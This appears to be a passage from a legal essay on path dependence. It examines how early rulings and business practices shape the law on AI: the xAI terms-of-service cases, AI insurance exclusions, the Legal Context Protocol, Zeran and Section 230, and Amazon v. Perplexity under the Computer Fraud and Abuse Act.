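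AI companies have given the theory some support. In July 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI was at the same time facing suits arguing that the company was responsible instead. A court would have little sympathy for such a defendant if the allegations are true, and a ruling that users are responsible for what they make with Grok could help xAI in other cases. But xAI would have good reasons to sue him even if it had no interest in precedent.

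Amazon's suit against Perplexity fits less well. Both companies expect more disputes about AI agents, so both had a reason to fight for a favourable rule. Amazon chose its opponent and a promising set of facts, and it won in the trial court, but it lost on appeal in a ruling that set a binding precedent against it.

### The xAI rulings

Two federal judges in California refused to enforce xAI's terms of service in 2026. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided on 13 August, a user accused the company of disclosing his private Grok queries to third parties. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas under a clause in its terms. In *Rose v. X.AI*, decided on 22 October, a subscriber complained that the company had renewed his $30-a-month subscription without making the renewal clear and that he could not cancel it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that xAI asked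 for arbitration in that case.

Both judges held that the notice of the terms was not conspicuous enough. Under the law they applied, terms can bind a user who never reads them, but only if the website displays them clearly and the user does something that unambiguously shows agreement. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the sign-up page in *Skaggs*. It had four buttons for creating an account, then a line for people who already had one, then empty space, and at the bottom a notice in grey text. The judge reasoned that a new user would choose a button, or at most read as far as the line for existing users. The notice on the chat page was also at the bottom, far from the box where users typed. Its links were white beside light grey text and were not underlined.

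xAI cited five earlier decisions that had gone its way or that of its affiliate X, and the judge distinguished all of them. In two, the plaintiffs had conceded that they saw the terms. A third had blue links placed between the buttons, and Goldman (2025), in *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld*, notes that the plaintiff had no lawyer. A fourth involved a notice banner displayed for a month, and the fifth had not considered whether a contract existed. Some of the company's favourable precedents therefore came from opponents who had not contested the main point or were poorly placed to do so. That is the kind of skew Galanter predicted, whether or not xAI sought it, but a judge who read the decisions closely could correct for it.

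*Rose* is harder to explain as careful management of precedent. xAI requested arbitration in *Rose* on the day it lost *Skaggs*, and ten weeks later it got a second unfavourable ruling on much the same grounds. It may have thought the risk was small, since neither order binds another judge.

The rulings show that users can sometimes sue in the court they chose despite a company's terms, but not that courts are generally keeping AI disputes out of arbitration. *Skaggs* did not involve arbitration. A transfer to Texas would have left the case in open court, but any appeal would have gone to the Fifth Circuit instead of the Ninth, so a forum-selection clause influences which judges make the law. *Rose* kept a dispute out of arbitration, but that dispute concerns billing, and the same notice rules would apply to a gym's website. Neither judge decided whether xAI had done anything wrong.

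A proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes that Grok itself produced has also survived an attempt to move it to Texas. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California declined to transfer or pause the case. It could eventually produce a ruling on responsibility for an AI system's output if the parties do not settle first.

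Other courts have enforced similar terms. A week before *Rose*, a federal judge in New York sent a user's suit against X to Texas (Goldman 2026, *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*). The link to the terms was near the sign-up button, and the user, who had no lawyer, later clicked "Got it" on a notice of changes. Companies can also fix a faulty page easily. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* describes the changes that *Skaggs* calls for as "trivially easy to implement", and a compulsory checkbox would avoid most of the argument. The route into court that these rulings opened may therefore be narrow and temporary.

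### When business builds on a rule

A ruling becomes harder to change once contracts, insurance and software depend on it, so rulings and business practice can reinforce each other. With AI agents, however, most practices so far came before the rulings.

Companies whose software shops for users often disclaim responsibility for the resulting transactions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Forum presents these disclaimers as ordinary risk management under existing law and does not trace them to any ruling on AI agents. Retailers have similar policies. Target, for example, treats an AI agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

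Courts can refuse to enforce these terms if they are so one-sided that they are unconscionable. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law in force in 49 states, also lets people escape some mistaken transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, and a company cannot remove that protection by contract. This is one reason shopping assistants ask for confirmation before they pay. Here the law has shaped software design, but through a statute that predates these products by decades. Whether an AI agent's click forms a contract at all is a separate question.

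Insurers also acted before the courts did. A business's general liability policy typically covers injuries, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. Older policies rarely mentioned AI, so they might cover harm from it by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that insurers had asked for such tools as risks grew, and counts at least 11 major lawsuits under way. The insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, covering any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

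Lawsuits helped prompt insurers' AI exclusions, but rulings on liability did not. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study finding that AI-related lawsuits rose 137 percent between 2024 and 2025. It also quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes, who said in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would read the exclusions.

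Insurers have adopted the exclusions more slowly than some people in the industry predicted. The co-founder of Testudo, a company that sells separate AI cover, expected 95 percent of insurers to use them immediately. But in September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Some insurers may prefer to charge more for the risk rather than exclude it, because a business that uses AI throughout its operations will not want a policy with a blanket AI exclusion.

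If the exclusions spread, they could also affect which disputes become precedents. Liability insurers, one of Galanter's standard examples of repeat players, usually run the defence when a policy covers a claim. A small shop whose policy excludes AI would have to defend itself, probably for the first time, and would have more reason to settle. It might also have too little money to be worth suing. Shops and insurers would also start to sue each other over what "arising out of" means.

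### Records of what an AI agent agreed to

Payment systems for AI agents have to give merchants a way to prove, in a chargeback, that a customer authorised a purchase she did not make herself. New protocols, shared formats that let different companies' software work together, can carry a message from the agent to the shop about what the user has allowed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises companies to record the type of purchase, the maximum amount, the permitted merchants, the timing, and how much discretion the software has over anything else. Such a record would make the dispute over the $160 shoes easy to resolve, because it would include the $100 limit.

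Card networks and fraud created the pressure to keep these records before courts had said much about AI agents. As late as October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

The Legal Context Protocol covers the terms of the sale. The American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger launched it in June 2026 with contributors including Google, IBM and Wayfair. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* sets out how it works:

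1. The merchant publishes its terms where software can find them.
2. Before buying, the AI agent downloads the terms and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document.
3. The agent checks this against the fingerprint the merchant has quoted, and the payment record stores it.
4. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either can compute the fingerprint again and show which version applied.

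The protocol proves what the terms were, but a court or arbitrator must decide whether they bind anyone. A merchant can also adopt much less than the full procedure. *The Standard*, a version of the Legal Context Protocol's specification published before the launch, requires only a link to the terms and makes the fingerprint optional. Accounts differ on whether the protocol can stop a bad purchase. PYMNTS reports that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that never blocks a payment.

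No ruling prompted the protocol either. Its sponsors rely on existing statutes about electronic contracts and wanted to act before judges did. In an April 2026 paper, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman argued that industry should build this legal infrastructure instead of leaving courts to define it case by case. The association has a commercial interest in this, since it is the world's largest private provider of dispute resolution. An optional field in the protocol names the procedure for resolving disputes. If merchants commonly choose arbitration, the protocol will improve the evidence in disputes that never reach a judge.

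Business practices that develop before courts rule can still make the law path dependent, because they influence what judges later see as normal. A judge who receives a neat record of the user's instruction, budget and approval may be inclined to treat the purchase as the user's act. If the record leaves out how the developer trained the software or which options it rejected, it will be harder to argue that the design was defective. Nobody has yet shown this effect in a ruling on AI agents, but the companies that design the records are well placed to benefit from it.

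### Can private practice keep options open?

Private rules may also prevent lock-in, because companies can rewrite contracts and standards much faster than courts can change doctrine. Amazon restored compulsory arbitration for its customers in August 2026, five years after dropping it. xAI's consumer terms, now issued under the name SpaceXSI, changed in April and again in October. An insurer can add or remove an exclusion when a policy renews, and the Legal Context Protocol allows new fields to be added. If an early ruling turned out badly, businesses could change their contracts to avoid its effects without waiting years for an appeal court to overturn it.

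This argument works well for terms that one company controls, but less well for shared standards. Once thousands of merchants, banks and developers have built software around the same record, most of them have to act together to change it. Insurance is in between, since insurers often have to file new wording with state regulators.

Companies also draft and rewrite the terms, while users mostly accept them or leave. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) now requires disputes to go to courts in two Texas counties, or to arbitration if that clause fails, and has users waive class actions. The fallback would not have helped in *Skaggs*, because a user who never agreed to the terms never agreed to arbitrate either. But if the company fixes its sign-up page, the new terms will let it choose where most disputes are heard.

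Since at least 2009, some courts have limited how freely companies can make such changes. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the terms of a rent-payment website. According to Goldman, the website's operator had kept the right to change the terms at any time without telling users, so under Maryland law its promise to arbitrate did not bind it. One of the three judges dissented. Under that reasoning, a company that wants to hold its users to arbitration has to accept some limits on changing its terms.

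## The 1997 ruling that set the reach of internet platform immunity

In November 1997, a federal appeals court interpreted one sentence of a new statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, in *Zeran v. America Online*. The sentence protects online services from liability for what their users post. Most American courts have since followed the ruling, although it was binding in only five states. Its lasting influence may be due to lock-in, but it may also have lasted because the judges read the statute correctly or because Congress was content with the result.

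### Publishers, distributors and two trial rulings

Under the common law of defamation, someone who passes on a false and damaging statement can be liable for it along with the person who first made it. The conditions for liability depend on the role of the person who passed it on.

| Role | Example | When liable for another person's defamatory statement |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Newspaper | On much the same terms as the author, even without knowing the statement was there |
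| Distributor | Bookshop, library | Only if it knew of the statement or had reason to know |
| Conduit | Telephone company | Almost never, because it has no control over what people say |

The lenient rule for distributors protects readers as well as shops. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in 1959 that a bookseller liable for every book in stock would sell only those he had inspected.

A court first had to fit an online service into this scheme in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), reprinted in Seltzer's *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* CompuServe gave subscribers access to more than 150 forums. A newsletter in the journalism forum called a rival publication a "start-up scam", and the rival sued CompuServe. An outside company managed the forum, and the newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no opportunity to read it first. The federal trial judge compared the service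 to a library or newsstand and ruled for CompuServe because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known about the statements.

In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy, a company similar to the defendant in *Cubby*, was a publisher. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had sued Prodigy after anonymous users accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, screened messages with software, published guidelines, and appointed volunteers who could delete posts, although it could not read all 60,000 new messages a day. The judge distinguished *Cubby* because Prodigy had both advertised and exercised editorial control. Prodigy had asked him not to decide questions that could affect a developing medium without a fuller record.

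A service that removed some bad posts therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that removed none. Ardia (2010), in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, calls this result perverse. The ruling did not bind any other judge, and RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports that the firm dropped its $200 million claim that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned. But members of Congress had already begun to respond to the ruling.

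### What Congress wrote

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted services to be able to remove offensive material without becoming liable for whatever they missed. Senator James Exon proposed criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills put both proposals into one law, for reasons that remain unclear (Rozenshtein 2024, *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*). President Clinton signed it in February 1996, less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling.

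The 26-word central provision of Section 230 forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". The committee's report lists overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. Congress could have done that by stating that removing some posts does not make a service the publisher of the rest. The provision goes further because it applies whether or not a service removes anything, but it does not mention distributors.

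The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Exon's criminal provisions in June 1997 because they violated the right to free speech. Section 230, the part of the law that protected online services, survived, and an appeals court first had to interpret it five months later.

### The Zeran case

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It listed "Ken" as the contact, with the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran ran his business from home, so he could not change the number. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post. More advertisements appeared over the following days, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. An Oklahoma City radio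 announcer then read the first post on the air and urged listeners to call.

Zeran sued AOL in April 1996. He did not sue the person who wrote the posts, who he said could not be identified because AOL kept poor records. AOL relied on Section 230, and the trial court ruled in its favor before hearing any evidence. On appeal, Zeran accepted that the statute ended publisher liability, but argued that distributor liability was a separate category, which Congress had left alone by using only the word "publisher". He argued that AOL knew about the posts because he had repeatedly told the company about them, so it should be liable as a bookshop would be.

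In *Zeran v. America Online*, three judges of the Fourth Circuit unanimously rejected the argument. Wilkinson's (1997) opinion starts from the meaning of "publisher". In defamation law, everyone who takes part in spreading a statement publishes it, and failing to remove someone else's statement can also count as publishing. Distributors are therefore one kind of publisher, though a plaintiff must also prove what they knew. Wilkinson reasoned that a service is still a publisher after it receives a complaint, because it must then decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, as publishers do.

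Wilkinson also predicted what would happen if services were liable after notice:

1. Each complaint would require a quick investigation and a legal judgment, which the number of posts would make impossible.
2. A service could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, so it would remove whatever anyone complained about, true or false.
3. A service that looked for harmful posts would find more of them and so acquire more knowledge, which would be a reason to stop looking.
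4. Anyone who disliked a post could create the basis for a lawsuit at no cost by sending a notice.

These are reasonable predictions, but the court had no evidence for them, since the case had ended at the pleading stage and the statute was 21 months old.

The judges needed to decide only whether a service could be liable for a defamatory post after receiving a complaint about it, but they described Section 230 as an immunity to "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for information from its users. They also said that courts could not entertain claims over a publisher's traditional editorial functions. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a contemporary critique, objects that the trial judge had reached the same result on narrower grounds. Later courts could have treated this broad language as *obiter dictum*, but they applied it to claims well outside defamation, including housing discrimination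 and unfair competition.

### How other courts took up the reading

Five months later, in *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., applied the same reading, although he did not have to follow the Fourth Circuit. AOL was paying the gossip columnist Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his reports, could require changes to them, and had advertised him to subscribers. Drudge falsely reported that a White House aide had a history of spousal abuse, and the aide sued both Drudge and AOL. The judge wrote that he would have sided with the aide if he were "writing on a clean slate", but he attributed this constraint to Congress in the opinion, which Seltzer reprints. He disliked the policy but thought the Fourth Circuit had read the statute correctly, so the case is weaker evidence of lock-in than his remark suggests.

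The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review *Zeran* in 1998, according to the Internet Law Treatise's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*. In 2001 the Florida Supreme Court called its reasoning persuasive and applied it to a negligence claim against AOL. A California appeals court rejected *Zeran* and allowed distributor liability, but the state's highest court reversed that decision in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), despite its misgivings about protecting people who knowingly spread defamation. By 2016, every other federal appeals court had adopted a similarly broad interpretation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Test of Time* (2016). This slightly overstates the agreement, because in 2003 the Seventh Circuit suggested that the sentence *Zeran* relied on might be only a definition and grant no immunity at all.

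The law firm Jaburg Wilk's undated note *Zeran v. AOL* counts at least 259 decisions that cite *Zeran*, compared with 645 that cite Section 230 itself. The count does not show whether *Zeran* changed the outcome of any case.

Ardia searched two legal databases and a collection of online-speech disputes for every decision up to September 2009 in which Section 230 came up as a defence. He excluded those that mentioned it only in passing and read the remaining 184. In 59.8 percent of them, the court held that the statute barred at least one claim. The annual number of decisions grew from four in 1997 to 40 in 2008. From 2000 on, the share in which the defence succeeded varied between 52 and 75 percent without a clear trend.

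More than a third of the claims in these cases survived the defence, though not necessarily because judges rejected *Zeran*. A claim could survive because the website had written the material itself, and some courts that did not uphold the defence dismissed the case on other grounds. Even successful defendants waited almost a year on average for a ruling.

### Ways around Zeran

Courts that wanted narrower protection have mostly left *Zeran* in place and found that particular claims fall outside it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a larger bench of the Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing site could be liable for questions it required users to answer about their sex and sexual orientation, because the site had written the questions. Daily Journal summarises the test as whether a site "materially contribute[s]" to the illegality of the content. A year later the same court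 let a claim proceed against Yahoo because the company had allegedly promised a woman to remove material and had not done so. An AOL employee had made Zeran a similar promise, but Zeran had not sued on it.

In 2018, Congress removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking. In 2020, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear a case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider how far Section 230 reaches. One of his arguments, which Rozenshtein recounts, is that Congress was unlikely to have abolished liability for knowing distribution in the 1996 law, because other parts of that law made people liable for knowingly displaying indecent material to children.

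The Court first took up Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had helped the group recruit by recommending its videos. They did not need the Court to overrule *Zeran*, because they claimed that recommending a video is more than publishing it. At the hearing, three justices said they were confused, and Justice Elena Kagan said that the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet". Justice Brett Kavanaugh preferred to keep the existing reading and leave any change to Congress. The Court found that the family had no valid claim under the anti-terrorism statute, so it did not interpret Section 230.

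In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and two neighbouring states, accepted much of the argument that the Supreme Court had avoided. A ten-year-old girl died after attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok's For You Page had shown her. The judges held that TikTok's selection of videos was its own expression and not merely information from another provider. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Third Circuit Butchers the Section 230 Decision* objects that the Constitution and Section 230 can both protect the same speech. The Second and Ninth Circuits had earlier protected recommendations, so a platform's immunity for them now depends on where the plaintiff sues.

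The Ninth Circuit narrowed the protection again in August 2026, when it held in *California v. Meta* that a company that loses a Section 230 argument in the trial court cannot appeal immediately (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). About 2,400 suits accusing social media companies of addicting young people can continue without waiting for an appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). AOL escaped Zeran's suit without a trial, and a company in the western states can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a case. If the judge refuses, however, the company may have to go through a trial before an appeal court considers the defence. Meta has already had to do so in Los Angeles, where a jury found against it and Google over harm to a young woman's mental health. Meta has asked the judge to set the verdict aside,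 arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts have weakened the law over the past three or four years until it has lost much of its usefulness. Lower courts have also begun to refuse protection to companies that "shape" content, a vague word that irritates Goldman (2026) in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. None of these rulings revives the claim that Zeran brought. A person who tells a website about a defamatory post and gets no response still generally has no case against the website.

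### Why the reading lasted

One can reasonably argue that *Zeran* lasted because it was right. A leading treatise of the time classified distributors as a kind of publisher, and Cox and Wyden have said that Wilkinson interpreted their provision correctly. Supporters such as the Cato Institute credit the protection with letting websites host the speech of millions of people.

Rozenshtein thinks the statute was ambiguous and that the evidence leans against the court's reading. *Stratton Oakmont* had treated publishers and distributors separately, and since Congress was responding to that ruling, it may have meant "publisher" to exclude distributors. He also doubts that the Congress that voted for Exon's criminal penalties was determined to keep government out of the internet. The views two sponsors gave many years later do not establish what the other members meant. He argues that large services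 would moderate posts even if it increased their legal risk, because users and advertisers avoid sites full of abuse, but concedes that smaller services might close.

Copyright law provides a rough test of Wilkinson's predictions, because Section 230 does not apply to it. Under a 1998 statute, a website that hosts infringing material keeps its protection from damages only if it removes the material after a proper complaint. Large platforms have grown under that rule, which suggests that handling notices is feasible. The comparison is less useful for assessing his fear that services would remove lawful posts, because a host still has little reason to resist a doubtful complaint, and judging whether a statement is false is often harder than judging whether a film is a copy.

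The argument that Congress approved of *Zeran* is weaker, because its silence could also reflect disagreement about a replacement or successful lobbying. Courts presume that lawmakers who re-enact a statute unchanged approve of its established interpretation, and Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 without touching *Zeran*. But that amendment was a small exception, prompted by harm that the broad reading had allowed. Passing any law is difficult, and the companies that benefit from the existing rule are among the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington.

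The evidence is consistent with courts agreeing with *Zeran* in the first decade and with some lock-in afterwards. The courts in Florida and California were free to reject *Zeran*, but they considered the alternative and followed *Zeran*. Their decisions were not fully independent, since each new court could see that a different answer would leave the internet under conflicting rules, but changing the rule would still have been fairly easy then. By the time of *Gonzalez*, justices were asking how a narrower reading would affect the digital economy, a question that did not depend on what Congress had meant in 1996.

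Section 230 disposed of so many cases that judges seldom had to work out how negligence, contract or product liability applies to a platform. The law professor Blake Reid calls the result "interpretative debt", and it has also made the rule harder to abandon. A court that abandoned *Zeran* today would face all the postponed questions at once, and each further year under the rule adds to them. This is a form of increasing returns that does not depend on the quality of the original reasoning. It is unknown whether the rule is also a remediable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. Answering that would require estimating the harm the rule causes and the disruption a change would bring, and Rozenshtein himself is undecided about the best policy.

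The history also shows that legislation does not always prevent path dependence, because a statute that overrides one early ruling can leave the law dependent on another. Congress took less than nine months to override an early ruling it disliked, but it did so in a sentence with two possible meanings. The first appeals court to choose between them largely determined what the statute did for the next quarter of a century.

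### Text that an AI system writes

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that "another" party provides. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the company that runs it appears at least partly responsible for them. Cox takes this view, according to Reason, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the *Gonzalez* hearing. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which families were suing over harm to young users, had not raised Section 230 as a defence.

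The opposing argument is that a chatbot's output depends on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote. Cistulli (2026) discusses two tests that courts developed for websites and could apply here: whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and whether it merely supplied a neutral tool. A word processor is plainly a neutral tool, but a system that invents a criminal conviction in reply to an innocent question is not, since nobody else supplied the false statement.

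Rulings on AI so far come from trial courts and mostly concern platforms that use it alongside their users' content. In a 2024 decision described by Crowell & Moring, a federal judge in California held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, *Forrest* (2024) and *Bouck* (2026), judges in the same state indicated that the protection might not cover advertisements that Meta's own AI tools had altered or enhanced. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns advertisers that platforms may lose their protection for AI-generated advertising if other courts agree. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that judges are more reluctant to dismiss such cases at the start. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a 2023 bill, would have excluded generative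 AI from the protection.

Section 230 is irrelevant to most of what AI agents do. If a shopping assistant spends $160 instead of $100, the customer's claim is about a purchase and does not treat anyone as a publisher. The case is harder if the assistant reads a seller's false description of a shoe, shortens it and recommends the product. The falsehood came from the seller, but the wording and the recommendation came from the software. An appeals court could decide only who was responsible for the false statement, or it could announce a rule for everything an AI system writes. The *Zeran* judges had the same choice between a narrow ruling and a broad one, and other courts went on to apply their broadest sentences.

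## Who enters a website when an AI agent does

Website owners sued to keep out other people's software long before AI agents existed. They relied first on trespass law and later on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and most of the disputes were about whether the software had permission to enter. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit had to decide who enters a website when software carries out a customer's request, a question whose answer earlier judges had mostly taken for granted. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

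### From trespass to hacking law

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal trial judge in California stopped an auction-comparison site from copying eBay's listings with about 100,000 automated requests a day. The judge relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property, and reasoned that eBay's computers could be harmed if other sites did the same. California's highest court limited this theory in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, but Intel's computers kept working normally, so the court found no trespass. To win a trespass claim of this kind in California, an owner therefore has to show that unwanted traffic harmed its computers or threatened to harm them.

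Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 to punish hackers. It extended the law in 1996 to computers used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every website, and owners can sue under it as well as prosecutors. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what an owner in Amazon's position must prove:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
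2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information as a result.
4. The computer was a protected one.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

The closest precedent for AI agents was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), also from the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social-media accounts in one place, and with users' permission it caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and continued. The judges held that users' permission was not enough to authorize access after that letter. They compared the company to someone who has a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and whom the bank can turn away whatever the friend wants. They also held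 that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

Two later rulings narrowed the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to search a licence-plate database. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad reason. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying public profiles was not access "without authorization". LinkedIn still won. Ropes & Gray notes that the trial judge found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its conduct.

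### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and includes an optional AI agent, which the court called the Assistant. At each step of a purchase, the Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers and gets back an instruction, such as where to click. Comet then sends a request from the customer's computer to Amazon and receives a new page.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps but never contact Amazon directly, at least on the facts before the appeals court. The opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes software that "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions. Perplexity also says login details stay on the customer's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

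The Assistant's traffic looks to Amazon like that of an ordinary person using a browser. Browsers send websites an identifying line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) places this choice at the centre of the dispute, since such a string would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant.

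### The complaint and the March injunction

According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause its shopping software, then brought it back disguised as normal Chrome traffic. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, and repeated this in a formal letter afterwards. On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued in San Francisco under the CFAA and California's similar statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. In the complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argues that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful.

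CX Dive reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of putting customer data at risk, keeping shoppers from the best prices and misappropriating Prime membership benefits. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes the company's remark that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements. Each company's legal position matches its commercial interest, so their motives are little help in deciding which position is right.

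On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted the preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Following *Power Ventures*, she treated the two permissions as separate requirements, so Amazon's letter was enough to end any rights Perplexity could claim through its users, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* explains. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (May 2026) described her order as extending the *Power Ventures* principle to AI agents.

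*Power Ventures* (2016) dealt mainly with authorisation, and the judges assumed without much discussion that the company itself had accessed Facebook. Ten years later, that assumption became part of the basis for the first injunction against an AI agent.

The injunction never took effect. It was due to start on 17 March, but two Ninth Circuit judges put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Outside groups then filed briefs. The News/Media Alliance (2026) supported Amazon, while EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported Perplexity. At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a decades-old law, according to Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With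 Perplexity AI* (2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel threw out the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The panel found for Perplexity on all four factors a court weighs before granting a preliminary injunction: likelihood of success, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Most of the opinion concerns the first.

The judges began with precedent and found no close match. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because its analysis concerned authorisation, and because that company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. They also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial judge had found no access by a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant also moves around the site, so the judges had to work out the meaning of "access" for themselves.

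The panel took its definition of access from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described it as "the act of entering a computer system" or part of one. To decide who had entered, the panel reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which implies a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel held that doing so did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers.

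The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. Lenity applies even in a civil suit like this one because the same words also define a crime. The panel thought Amazon's theory would require a new interpretation far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking. The theory could also make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access, which the judges doubted Congress had intended.

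The California claim failed for the same reason. California's statute defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, but the panel held that the user was still the person responsible.

The panel also thought Amazon had weak evidence of harm. It considered a worse shopping experience too abstract a harm, and expected customers who had chosen to use the Assistant to blame it for a poor purchase. It also thought the evidence of cybersecurity risk was limited. The judges added that blocking the Assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

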